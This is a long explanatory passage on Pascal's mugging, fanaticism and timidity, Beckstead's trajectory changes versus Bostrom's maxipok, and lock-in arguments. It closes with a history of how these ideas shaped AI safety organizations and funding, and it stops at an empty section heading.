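In the last column, a bigger claim is worth less. Karnofsky thought this was the right way to treat the mugger's threats, since a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred and so deserves more attention.

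The result depends on the bell curve, which has very thin tails. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the curve gives any action a chance of less than 1 in 10^23 of being worth more than 10, which all but rules out an enormous benefit. Ord agreed in the comments that raw estimates need adjusting, but thought a bell curve was the wrong starting assumption for cases like the mugger's, even on a logarithmic scale.

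Karnofsky also allowed for a logarithmic scale, which discounts large estimates less severely. Suppose that one standard deviation among charities is a factor of ten, and that a project is estimated to be a million times (10^6) as good as the typical charity. If the estimate's typical error is a factor of a thousand (10^3), the adjusted exponent is 6 ÷ (1 + 3²) = 0.6, and the project is probably about four times as good as the typical charity. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the exponent is 3 and the project is a thousand times as good.

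This is a serious problem for estimates as rough as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's for biosecurity. But the size of the adjustment depends on what counts as a comparable action, which Karnofsky admitted is debatable. The record of ordinary charities is good evidence about how often projects fail, but weaker evidence about how much good a project would do if it prevented extinction.

Doubt about an argument can also make a tiny probability larger. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed this for safety reports on physics experiments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A report's figure holds only if its reasoning is sound, so the full risk is:

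(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

If a report estimates the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is, then the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, or about a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

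Karnofsky thought this kind of correction was too weak for claims of enormous benefit. Even after a discount for a 90 percent chance that the argument is worthless, a tenth of the claimed benefit remains, which is still an astronomical amount.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead argued in two chapters of his thesis that refusing every long shot also has drawbacks. He imagined a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, with a slightly lower chance of working, and keeps making such offers. The figures below come from a later version in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), where each trade lowers the chance by 0.1 percent.

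| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

(The thesis had 10,000 trades that each cost 0.01 percent, and gave the last ticket a chance of about 1 in 20,000. The correct figure is 37 percent.)

Each trade looks worthwhile, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. A theory is *reckless* if it accepts every trade and *timid* if it turns one down no matter how large the prize. The only alternative is to rank every ticket above the one before it but not the last above the first, which makes the ranking inconsistent. Beckstead thought that reducing existential risk might seem strange for the same reason that taking the devil's last ticket does.

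The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose 10 trillion years of happy life comes close to that limit. One coin toss gives 10 trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. The timid person has to choose the first toss, giving up a 50 percent chance of a vastly longer happy life to avoid a 50 percent chance of one more hour of misery.

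A limit on how bad an outcome can be has a worse implication. If 10 trillion people suffering for a year is already close to the limit, the timid person would accept an even chance that 10^80 people suffer rather than 10 trillion, in return for an even chance that one person enjoys two pleasant days rather than one.

A limit also makes the value of saving humanity depend on distant events. If enough happy civilizations exist in galaxies humans will never reach, the universe is already close to the limit, and saving humanity would add almost no value.

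Recklessness avoids these results but leads to an obsession with infinity. A reckless person will give up any certain number of happy years for a chance, however small, of some much larger finite number. Living forever is better than any finite number, so the same chance of living forever must be better still. Beckstead imagined descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. They could build a utopia, but if they were reckless they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even as the research kept failing.

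A well-known problem with inconsistent rankings is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each swap and end up where they started, but with less money. Beckstead thought this was a small danger in practice, because people notice what is happening and stop.

He had no solution to the paradox. He advised using ordinary expected value for finite outcomes, and assuming that whatever helps future generations most also gives them the best chance of finding infinite value, if there is any to find. Someone in 1500 who wanted instant long-distance communication, for example, would have done better to become a teacher than to try to design a telephone. If that assumption failed, he would switch to the timid approach. He knew the combination was inconsistent, but pointed out that physicists used Niels Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom for more than a decade because they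 had nothing better.

A limit on value doesn't necessarily defeat his case for the far future either, because the argument works much as before if the limit is high enough. Long shots lose most of their value only if the limit is low.

### Fanaticism and its critics

Later writers mostly call recklessness *fanaticism*, a word Beckstead used only for cases involving infinite goods. Much of the work since has been about whether those who reject fanaticism have a workable alternative.

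Beckstead and Thomas added an argument against timidity that starts with a raffle. A ticket has a 10 percent chance of winning, and a win sets off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 instead, but in 1 percent of the cases where it goes off, it will save only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The engineer then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and taking one more life off the lesser one. After 1,000 rounds, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every round was an improvement, the final machine is better than the first, even though its chance of saving anyone is slightly lower. A timid theory has to reject some trade of this kind.

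If someone ignores very small probabilities, which seems a simpler solution, the result depends on how finely they describe the outcomes. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a person who listed them separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of possible values, which avoids this problem but is still timid.

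Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), accepts a conclusion that most people find absurd, that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can be better than a certain but modest one. In the paper's opening example, according to an EA Forum summary, someone with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has a minute chance of creating astronomically many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks that rejecting the conclusion has stranger consequences than funding the research. One is that the right choice could depend on events the chooser can't affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt. Another is that people would often have to rank two gambles one way while already knowing that they would rank them differently if they learned more.

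In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examined Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places and times, and Wilkinson's argument about how people would rank gambles if they learned more. He found that the general principles behind these arguments conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions support it.

The conflict is easiest to see in a gamble with a 1 in 2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1 in 4 chance of saving 4, a 1 in 8 chance of saving 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the expected total is infinite. A fanatic who values lives equally would therefore prefer the gamble to any of its possible outcomes, and would give up however many lives they had won to play again. It is hard to see how a gamble could be better than every outcome it might have.

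People who find these arguments inconclusive may still be unable to avoid recklessness. Beckstead argued that anyone who maximizes expected value across the moral theories they find possible, and gives any credence at all to a reckless one, will end up reckless themselves. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar argument in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. But this argument also relies on expected value, applied to moral theories instead of outcomes, so someone who distrusts expected value for outcomes has reason to distrust it here too.

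### Are the real probabilities tiny?

Defenders of existential risk reduction can accept that Pascal's mugging is a problem but deny that it applies to their argument, because the probabilities they cite are not tiny. The 2008 poll's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 percent, and Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6. If an engineer warned that a bridge had a 1 in 6 chance of collapsing, nobody would dismiss the warning as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post on LessWrong, criticizes the habit of calling any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. Beckstead's argument explicitly assumes that humanity can change its course in "not-ridiculously-small ways".

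But a donor doesn't control what humanity does. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose that £1 billion of grants would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. A gift of £10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so it lowers the chance by 1 in 10 billion. They expect at least 10^14 future people:

10^−10 × 10^14 = 10,000 lives

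The best charities working on present problems save about 4 lives for the same money. The gift to AI safety therefore looks 2,500 times as good, but it will almost certainly make no difference. The odds are even longer than they appear, because the 10^14 figure is an average. It comes from a 0.1 percent chance that 10 billion people will live in every century for a billion years, a total of 10^17 people. The donation therefore buys a 1 in 10 trillion chance of bringing that future about.

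Whether this is too small to count depends on the threshold and what it is applied to. With a threshold of 1 in a trillion, the chance of averting a catastrophe counts but the chance of securing the billion-year future does not. With a threshold of 1 in a billion, each of 100,000 donors should keep their £10,000 because each donation's chance falls below it, although together the donations would have given a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. It would be odd if a project were worthwhile for one billionaire but not for many people with the same total. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine the case for putting the far future first.

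The crowd's project also works in a known way, unlike the mugger's promise. Researchers can measure how often asteroids hit the Earth, or test whether a vaccine protects people. Such research helps answer Karnofsky's objection, since better evidence means a smaller adjustment. It helps much less with Bostrom's 10^−20, because no experiment could distinguish a change that small from zero or from a change in the wrong direction.

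Pascal's mugging can also be presented without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, citing only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. If the future is large enough, that chance could outweigh the price of the beer. A defender of existential risk reduction has to explain why a £10,000 gift is different, and the best answer is that there is evidence about whether the gift would help or harm the long-term future.

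### Does our influence fade?

A project that clearly works today may not matter in a million years. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the value of the future grows faster than people's ability to affect it shrinks. The record of forecasting is discouraging. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell towards chance about five years out, and Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead.

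Some things about the far future are easy to predict, such as that there will be more than a hundred stars in a billion years. The important question is whether an action now makes some valuable state of the world more likely then. Someone might improve a country's political institutions for a century, but other events would probably determine what those institutions were like after a million years.

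Extinction is the best candidate for a lasting effect. Greaves and colleagues compare history to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole. Extinction is such a hole, because once humanity is extinct, it will almost certainly stay extinct. Survival is less secure, because later dangers could undo the benefit of avoiding an earlier one.

Tarsney built two models of how influence fades. In one, humanity stays on Earth and the value of each year eventually stops growing. In the other, people settle space and the value of each year grows with the cube of time. To simplify, suppose the effect of an action taken today fades by a fraction *r* every year. Its total value is then proportional to 1/*r* if humanity stays on Earth and to 1/*r*^4 if it settles space. When influence fades a tenth as fast, the total is 10 times as large in the first case and 10,000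 times as large in the second.

Suppose that influence almost certainly fades by 0.1 percent a year, but that there is a 1 in a million chance that it fades a thousand times more slowly. If people remain on Earth, that chance adds only a thousandth to the expected value, but if they settle space, it contributes a million times as much as all the other expected value.

Tarsney's results are similarly mixed. The case for putting the far future ahead of helping people now looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. But on some plausible views of the world, that case depends heavily on those probabilities, so someone who would refuse Pascal's mugger may want to reject this argument too.

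## Is preventing catastrophe the only way to improve the far future?

The values and institutions of the next few centuries may shape the following million years. If so, improving them could do as much good as preventing a catastrophe. Under maxipok, such an improvement counts only if it also changes the probability of catastrophe. Beckstead thought this was a mistake, and in 2013 he proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's argument.

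### The weak premise

Beckstead set out the astronomical waste argument in five premises and a conclusion:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If so, what matters most is maximizing humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions reduce existential risk by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
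5. If maximizing that potential matters most and some actions reduce existential risk by such amounts, then the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions affect existential risk.

The first four premises do not support the fifth. Extinction would be a far greater loss than slightly worse social norms, but which problem is better to work on also depends on how hard each one is and how many people already work on it. Suppose a sum of money could either lower existential risk by one in 10 million or make the whole future one millionth better. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, the improvement is worth eight times as much as the reduction in risk.

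Beckstead repaired the argument by replacing "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory" in the last three steps. He used "trajectory" to mean the broad course of the future, including how rich, happy and knowledgeable people are at each point. Preventing a catastrophe is one way to change it, so the new argument has weaker assumptions, but Beckstead admitted that it also gives less guidance.

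His thesis distinguishes three kinds of benefit:

- *Proximate benefits* are the fairly predictable, short-run effects of an action. Curing a child's blindness gives that child a better life.
- *Speeding up development* brings later stages of history forward. Thomas Edison's light bulb did this, because someone else would have invented one eventually.
- *Trajectory changes* alter the course of history as well as its timing. Saving a well-loved species of dolphin would be a small one. The US Constitution is a historical example, because its framers could easily have written a different document and it is now hard to amend.

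To compare them, Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years. If it did, he gave it at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion years by settling other stars:

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion expected years

Lowering existential risk by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years. Making the present century twice as good is worth only 100 years, and he thought people could speed up progress by a few decades at best. Leaving aside ripple effects, reducing risk does far more good than improving this century or speeding up progress. But making every future year one millionth better is also worth about 10,000 years, so these figures give no reason to prefer reducing risk to other trajectory changes.

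Beckstead thought the adjustment gave some support to broad work, such as improving education, science or politics, though he didn't claim that broad work was always better. Researchers can study how to stop an asteroid, but small trajectory changes are hard to plan. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, for example. Beckstead also came to see reducing suffering on factory farms as less important compared with other causes, because he believed it did little to shape the far future.

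### Four assumptions about value

Beckstead's thesis gives names to the three assumptions described earlier about the value of long periods of history, and adds a fourth about risk.

| Assumption | What it means | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Period Independence | What a period adds to the value of history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods | Views on which good lives count for less once there have been many, or on which history should improve steadily |
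| Additionality | A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one | Strict person-affecting views |
| Temporal Impartiality | The value of a period doesn't depend on when it occurs | Pure time preference |
| Risk Neutrality | An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value | Ignoring small probabilities, or preferring a safe option with a lower expected value |

He defended Period Independence much as he objected to limits on value, by arguing that the importance of saving humanity shouldn't depend on distant events. He thought it would be unreasonable for world leaders planning an asteroid defence to care less about it after discovering that vast numbers of people in an unreachable region had once had wonderful lives.

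Beckstead's four assumptions don't imply Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. The total view implies it, because enough tiny amounts of well-being add up to more than any fixed total. But someone can accept Beckstead's assumptions and value each life by how far its well-being is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 2, a life at 100 adds 98 and a life at 1 subtracts 1, so no number of lives at 1 could outweigh the ten billion.

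The assumptions that make losing the whole future an enormous loss also make losing 1 percent of its value an enormous loss, because none of them is specifically about extinction.

### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent Bostrom his argument before publishing it. Bostrom replied that anyone can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best" and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He thought a useful principle had to reflect facts about the world.

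He also pointed out that maxipok already covers many trajectory changes, because getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe. Maxipok would recommend better schools if they were the best way to reduce existential risk, so it does not favor targeted projects.

Bostrom acknowledged that if likely futures don't divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, people need a more complicated calculation than maxipok. But he thought extinction was close to all-or-nothing, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. Yudkowsky likewise argued that real existential risks tend to have thresholds, and gave a version of Parfit's comparison as an example. Bostrom accepted that some things, such as humanity's values and its ability to coordinate, might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by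 degrees.

The disagreement is about how much surviving civilizations would differ in value. If nearly all of them would achieve about the same value, following maxipok forgoes very little. Suppose instead that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and that survivors would on average achieve half of the possible value. Raising that average from 50 to 60 percent would do as much good as raising the chance of survival from 80 to 96 percent.

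### Would smaller changes last?

When Beckstead published the adjustment online, one reader doubted that anything short of an existential catastrophe would have permanent effects. The reader argued that later people will know far more than we do and can change whatever they dislike. Reforms to the English language, American politics or the New York subway would therefore matter as little in five thousand years as changes to Old Kingdom Egypt matter now. The reader made an exception for a tyranny that could enforce its constitution forever, but considered that an existential catastrophe too.

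Beckstead cited Hanson's suggestion that base ten mathematics or even the Windows operating system might conceivably last for trillions of years. The reader called this preposterous. Beckstead later apologized for having been defensive, and accepted that people with roughly the right values would probably find and repair most flaws. He then offered more careful examples of flaws that might remain:

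- An early civilization divides up resources according to wealth, and the people who would use them best get a small share.
- A constitution favors some classes of people, and the large majority needed to amend it never forms.
- A technical standard is slightly worse than another, but replacing it would cost more than it was worth.

Another reader suggested that values might drift. Later people would then leave a flaw in place because they no longer saw it as one.

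These examples show how a flaw could last, but not how anyone today could prevent it. The sceptical reader asked which of the theologian Peter Abelard's effects on modern values anyone in the twelfth century could have predicted. Beckstead answered that he expected the effects of broad work to be unpredictable. That answer isn't enough, because an entirely unpredictable effect is as likely to be bad as good. Broad work is worth doing for the far future only if some changes, such as better collective judgment, tend to help across many possible futures.

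### Value as the area under a curve

Ord later developed a way to compare lasting changes in the same units. On a graph with time along the bottom and the value of each year up the side, the area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the area between the old curve and a new one is the value of a change. The method works for any theory on which value adds up and each part of it belongs to a particular time. Like Beckstead, Ord rejects pure time preference.

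He describes four simple kinds of change:

- An *advancement* makes everything happen earlier by a fixed amount, such as one year.
- A *speed-up* makes progress permanently faster, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101.
- A *gain* adds the same amount of value to every year. Saving a species or a work of art might do this, if its value depends on how long it lasts.
- An *enhancement* makes every year better by the same percentage, as wiser values might.

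Suppose humanity has a million years left, and the value of a year rises in a straight line from 1 now to 19 at the end. The average is 10 and the total is 10 million. The table shows what each change adds in this future and then in two others. One lasts ten times as long. In the other, the value of a year rises from 1 to 199, so the average is 100.

| Change | Original future | Ten times as long | Ten times as good on average |
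|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 18 | 18 | 198 |
| Speed-up of 1 percent | 90,000 | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 per year | 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1 percent | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

The figures for advancements and speed-ups assume that humanity's end date stays fixed. If faster progress also brings the end closer, as in Forethought's example of the weapon, the advancement in the original future loses 1 and the speed-up loses about 99,000.

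Reducing existential risk enough to raise the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, the same as making every year 1.25 percent better. This supports Beckstead's point that the size of the future is no reason to favor reducing existential risk over improving the future in other ways.

A change counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If later generations would have adopted the same values anyway, adopting them now helps only until they would have done so. Ord gives the example of agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever started it first probably brought the benefits forward without permanently speeding up history. Preventing extinction passes this test much more easily, because later generations can't undo extinction. Ord thinks the best candidates for enhancements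 are improvements to values that are about to become locked in.

### The case against a two-way split

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that such moments may come this century, and that following maxipok in them can be harmful. In their example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make civilization 5 percent worse forever.

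If the future without this government is worth 100, the choice is between:

- No world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- World government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Maxipok recommends the government, although it makes the future worse on average. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts:

(change in the chance of survival × old value if humanity survives) + (new chance of survival × change in that value)

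Here the sum is (0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4. They call the first term the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. With the same loss of freedom, the government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

They then restate maxipok as a claim that can be true or false: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact.

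Preventing catastrophe would be the only way to improve the far future if almost all possible futures were either nearly worthless or about equally good, and nothing people did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothesis *Dichotomy* and consider several reasons to believe it.

One version of Bostrom's idea that good civilizations converge appeals to wealth. People soon run out of selfish uses for money, so the very rich people of the future might spend most of theirs on doing good. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as living as long as possible or owning more galaxies than anyone else. People might also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill space with temples to their god. One reader replied that people who sincerely want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share evidence. That helps only if such people control most of the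 resources.

Futures might also be about equally good if value has a ceiling. This idea faces the problem of unlimited badness described earlier. The ceiling would also have to happen to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't already there.

The remaining argument is that the best way to use resources may be over a thousand times better than how people would otherwise probably use them. A civilization that failed to find it would then achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some reports of human experience support this. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, the senses usually respond to a stimulus in proportion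 to its logarithm, so much stronger stimuli feel only somewhat stronger. And few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems right given how little anyone knows about minds unlike ours.

Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other, different groups might control different parts of space. If one group used 30 percent of the resources perfectly and the rest went to waste, the future would achieve 30 percent of its potential. Increasing that group's share to 31 percent would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. This is their most persuasive argument, because it allows for futures of intermediate value even if each group's territory is either excellent or worthless. One reader objected that with a vast number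 of groups, the differences would average out and nobody could do much to change the total. The argument is therefore strongest if a few large powers divide up space.

They also argue that someone who is unsure whether futures divide sharply should assign some probability to an outcome in the middle. They acknowledge an exception if the sharply divided possibilities might involve so much more value that they dominate the average. But giving those possibilities extra weight for that reason leads back to fanaticism.

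### Lock-in and the replies

A wide range of possible futures would not matter if people could permanently affect only whether humanity survives. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) doubt there is a clear way for better values or institutions to last as extinction does. They add that people have tried to influence both for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and that any estimate of the benefits would depend heavily on subjective guesses. In their view, the standard argument supports spending much more on reducing risks from technology, but not the broader claim that many kinds of work greatly improve the far future. They are more hopeful about a few exceptions, such as investing money for future philanthropists to spend.

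MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways in which values and institutions could persist. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they could copy themselves exactly and check their goals against stored originals. Groups that settled other stars might be able to defend their territory against much stronger attackers, which would make the first division of space permanent. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and then acquire the AI needed to rule forever. MacAskill and Assadi think such lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

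If the forecasts are right, this answers Greaves and Tarsney's doubt about persistence. But one reader questioned whether even an AI's goals would stay fixed, since the concepts it used to understand them might change as it learned more about the world.

MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on *grand challenges*, which they define as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Governments could delay lock-in by temporarily banning space settlement or requiring major treaties to come up for renewal. They could improve what gets locked in by preventing any one country or company from controlling advanced AI.

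Critics have objected that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim than Bostrom made, since a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. One critic wrote that to replace maxipok, they would need to show that people who pursued grand challenges would do better than people who followed maxipok. Another thought maxipok was easier to agree on, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values should last.

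The critic who defended maxipok as a rule of thumb also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them.

This reply doesn't cover the world government that makes everything 5 percent worse, or an even division of space between a good civilization and a useless one. But it may cover most of what is at stake. A lock-in that destroys 95 percent of the future's value does 19 times as much harm as one that destroys 5 percent. If both are equally likely and equally easy to prevent, people who follow maxipok will work on the more important one. The milder kind deserves as much attention only if it is much more common or much easier to prevent.

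*Beyond Maxipok*, a LessWrong post, takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that most of the expected value lies in a group of great futures that are about equally good, but argues that humanity is very unlikely to reach one by luck, since it would have to get many separate decisions right. Humanity would need a way of governing itself that kept finding and correcting its own mistakes. Once established, such a system would tend to preserve itself, so helping to create one is another way to have a lasting effect, besides preventing catastrophe.

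The post warns against choosing a particular system now, because nobody knows what it would have to include. A dictatorship might also reflect carefully and preserve itself, yet miss what is valuable. For now, the post recommends encouraging honesty, cooperation and moral seriousness, and studying what good government of this kind would require. This is close to the broad work Beckstead had in mind, but the post explains more clearly why its effects might last.

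## How far did these arguments shape the priorities of AI safety?

The arguments of 2003 to 2013 give people a reason to put existential risk first, but they don't give anyone a reason to put AI first among existential risks. The size of the future can't settle that, because it is the same whichever danger people avert. Take Ord's estimates for the next century, 10 percent for AI and 3 percent for engineered pandemics, and suppose that the same money could remove either a thousandth of the AI risk or a hundredth of the pandemic risk. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the gains are:

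AI: 0.10 × 0.001 × 10^16 = 10^12 lives

Pandemics: 0.03 × 0.01 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^12 lives

The pandemic work is three times as good as the AI work, and would be even if only 10 billion lives were at stake. Ranking AI first requires a further claim about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much people can do about it.

### The missing step

Luke Muehlhauser made one version of that claim in 2013, in an online comment on Beckstead's proposal to replace maxipok. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studied how to make superintelligent machines safe. He thought superintelligence was largely inevitable and a uniquely foreseeable source of lasting change. If so, nearly everything people do for the far future must work by affecting how superintelligence develops.

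Muehlhauser's argument goes further than calling AI the largest risk. If he was right, superintelligence would also determine which values and institutions last, so even someone who preferred Beckstead's trajectory changes to Bostrom's maxipok should work on AI.

Other readers questioned the premises. Muehlhauser had first written that the superintelligence would be a "singleton", a single agent in control of the world. When a reader asked why there would be only one, he deleted the word and said his point didn't need it. Another reader thought human-level AI might prove so hard and take so long that people in 2013 could do little to influence it.

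Even if everything depends on superintelligence, it doesn't follow that people should work on it directly. Someone had told Muehlhauser that the ripple effects of giving to the Against Malaria Foundation would do more for the development of superintelligence than AI risk research would. He found this implausible but admitted that nobody understood such effects well, including those of his own institute's research.

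Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, thought of the future as a pass-fail test. Humanity passes if somebody builds a self-improving AI that remains stable and pursues what people would want on reflection, before some other event makes that permanently impossible. He thought the most likely such event was the arrival of a self-improving AI without those goals. He put AI first because he thought the problem was hard and humanity was far behind on it. Someone who considered the problem easy, or trusted the likely builders to be competent, should in his view concentrate on something else, such as preventing a war fought with nanotechnology.

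He also wrote that his case for this work did not rest only on astronomical waste. Beckstead agreed, and thought that whether AI safety was a promising cause depended less on astronomical waste than on "messy details", such as how well humanity would respond without extra help, how much effort was already going into the problem and what else the money could do.

Beckstead wrote his post because a number of effective altruists cited Bostrom's astronomical argument as their main reason for putting existential risk first. From informal conversations, he also believed that some people's interest in AI safety depended heavily on it. His report is good evidence that the argument persuaded people, but it doesn't show how many, because he gave no count.

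In MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview from July 2013, Muehlhauser recalled that he had held a person-affecting view until he encountered ideas that made him care about future people roughly as much as present ones. When others raised the same view, he told them about those ideas, usually starting with physics, where many accounts of time treat the future as no less real than the present. Beckstead replied that this is a strong objection only to views that favor people because they exist now, not to views that leave people out because their existence depends on our choices. Even if Muehlhauser had kept his old view, he might still have worried about superintelligence, which could kill people already alive.

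### Organizations and money

The worry about uncontrollable machines is older than any of these arguments. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky's institute, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and renamed MIRI in 2013, is also older than Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste. Its original purpose was to bring about superintelligence sooner, and Yudkowsky only later came to see uncontrolled superintelligence as the main danger. The astronomical arguments can't explain why the institute began, though they probably helped it find supporters.

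The link between these arguments and research priorities is much clearer at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and directed until it closed in 2024. He had listed badly programmed superintelligence as an existential risk in 2002, and at the institute he could choose colleagues and research topics based on what he thought mattered most.

Effective altruism then brought the ideas to people deciding how to use their money and careers. The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that the movement originally concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. Beckstead's career shows how closely the groups were connected. MIRI reported that by the summer of 2013 he had been director of research at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and a summer analyst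 at GiveWell. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just become a research fellow at Bostrom's institute.

The movement's careers service, 80,000 Hours, began in 2011 and first became known for advising some people to earn to give, or take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary. In 2012 one of its founders, MacAskill, gave this advice to Sam Bankman-Fried, an undergraduate who later ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The service later ranked AI among the world's most pressing problems, and in 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AI. It has argued both that future generations matter and that advanced AI may arrive soon, so its readers could have taken up AI safety for either reason.

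The largest funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky helped to set up. In 2011 he had argued against taking rough estimates of expected value literally, and in 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he had changed his mind about AI and made it one of Open Philanthropy's priorities. He thought few people were working on the risks, and he gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of transforming the world within twenty years, a kind of claim about AI that the arguments from astronomical stakes don't include.

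Some of the money that followed is shown here, including commitments by the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by FTX. Crary gives the Future Fund's figures.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million |
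| 2022 | Future Fund | Centre for Effective Altruism | $14 million |
| 2022 | Future Fund | Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors | $15 million |
| 2022 | Future Fund | Fellowships, prizes and similar projects | About $7 million |

Several people from the earlier debates went on to work in grantmaking or policy research. Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 and worked on its grants for reducing global catastrophic risks. He left to lead the Future Fund and resigned in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015. Matheny, who had calculated the value of stopping asteroids, became the first director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and later head of the RAND Corporation, a large American policy research organization.

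People who had made or accepted the arguments went on to direct a great deal of money, but their careers don't show that any particular grant depended on the argument about trillions of future lives. Georgetown's center, for example, advises policymakers on AI and national security, which someone could support without caring about the far future. Open Philanthropy also had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made the 2016 grant, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave MIRI.

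### From Bostrom's book to the 2023 statement

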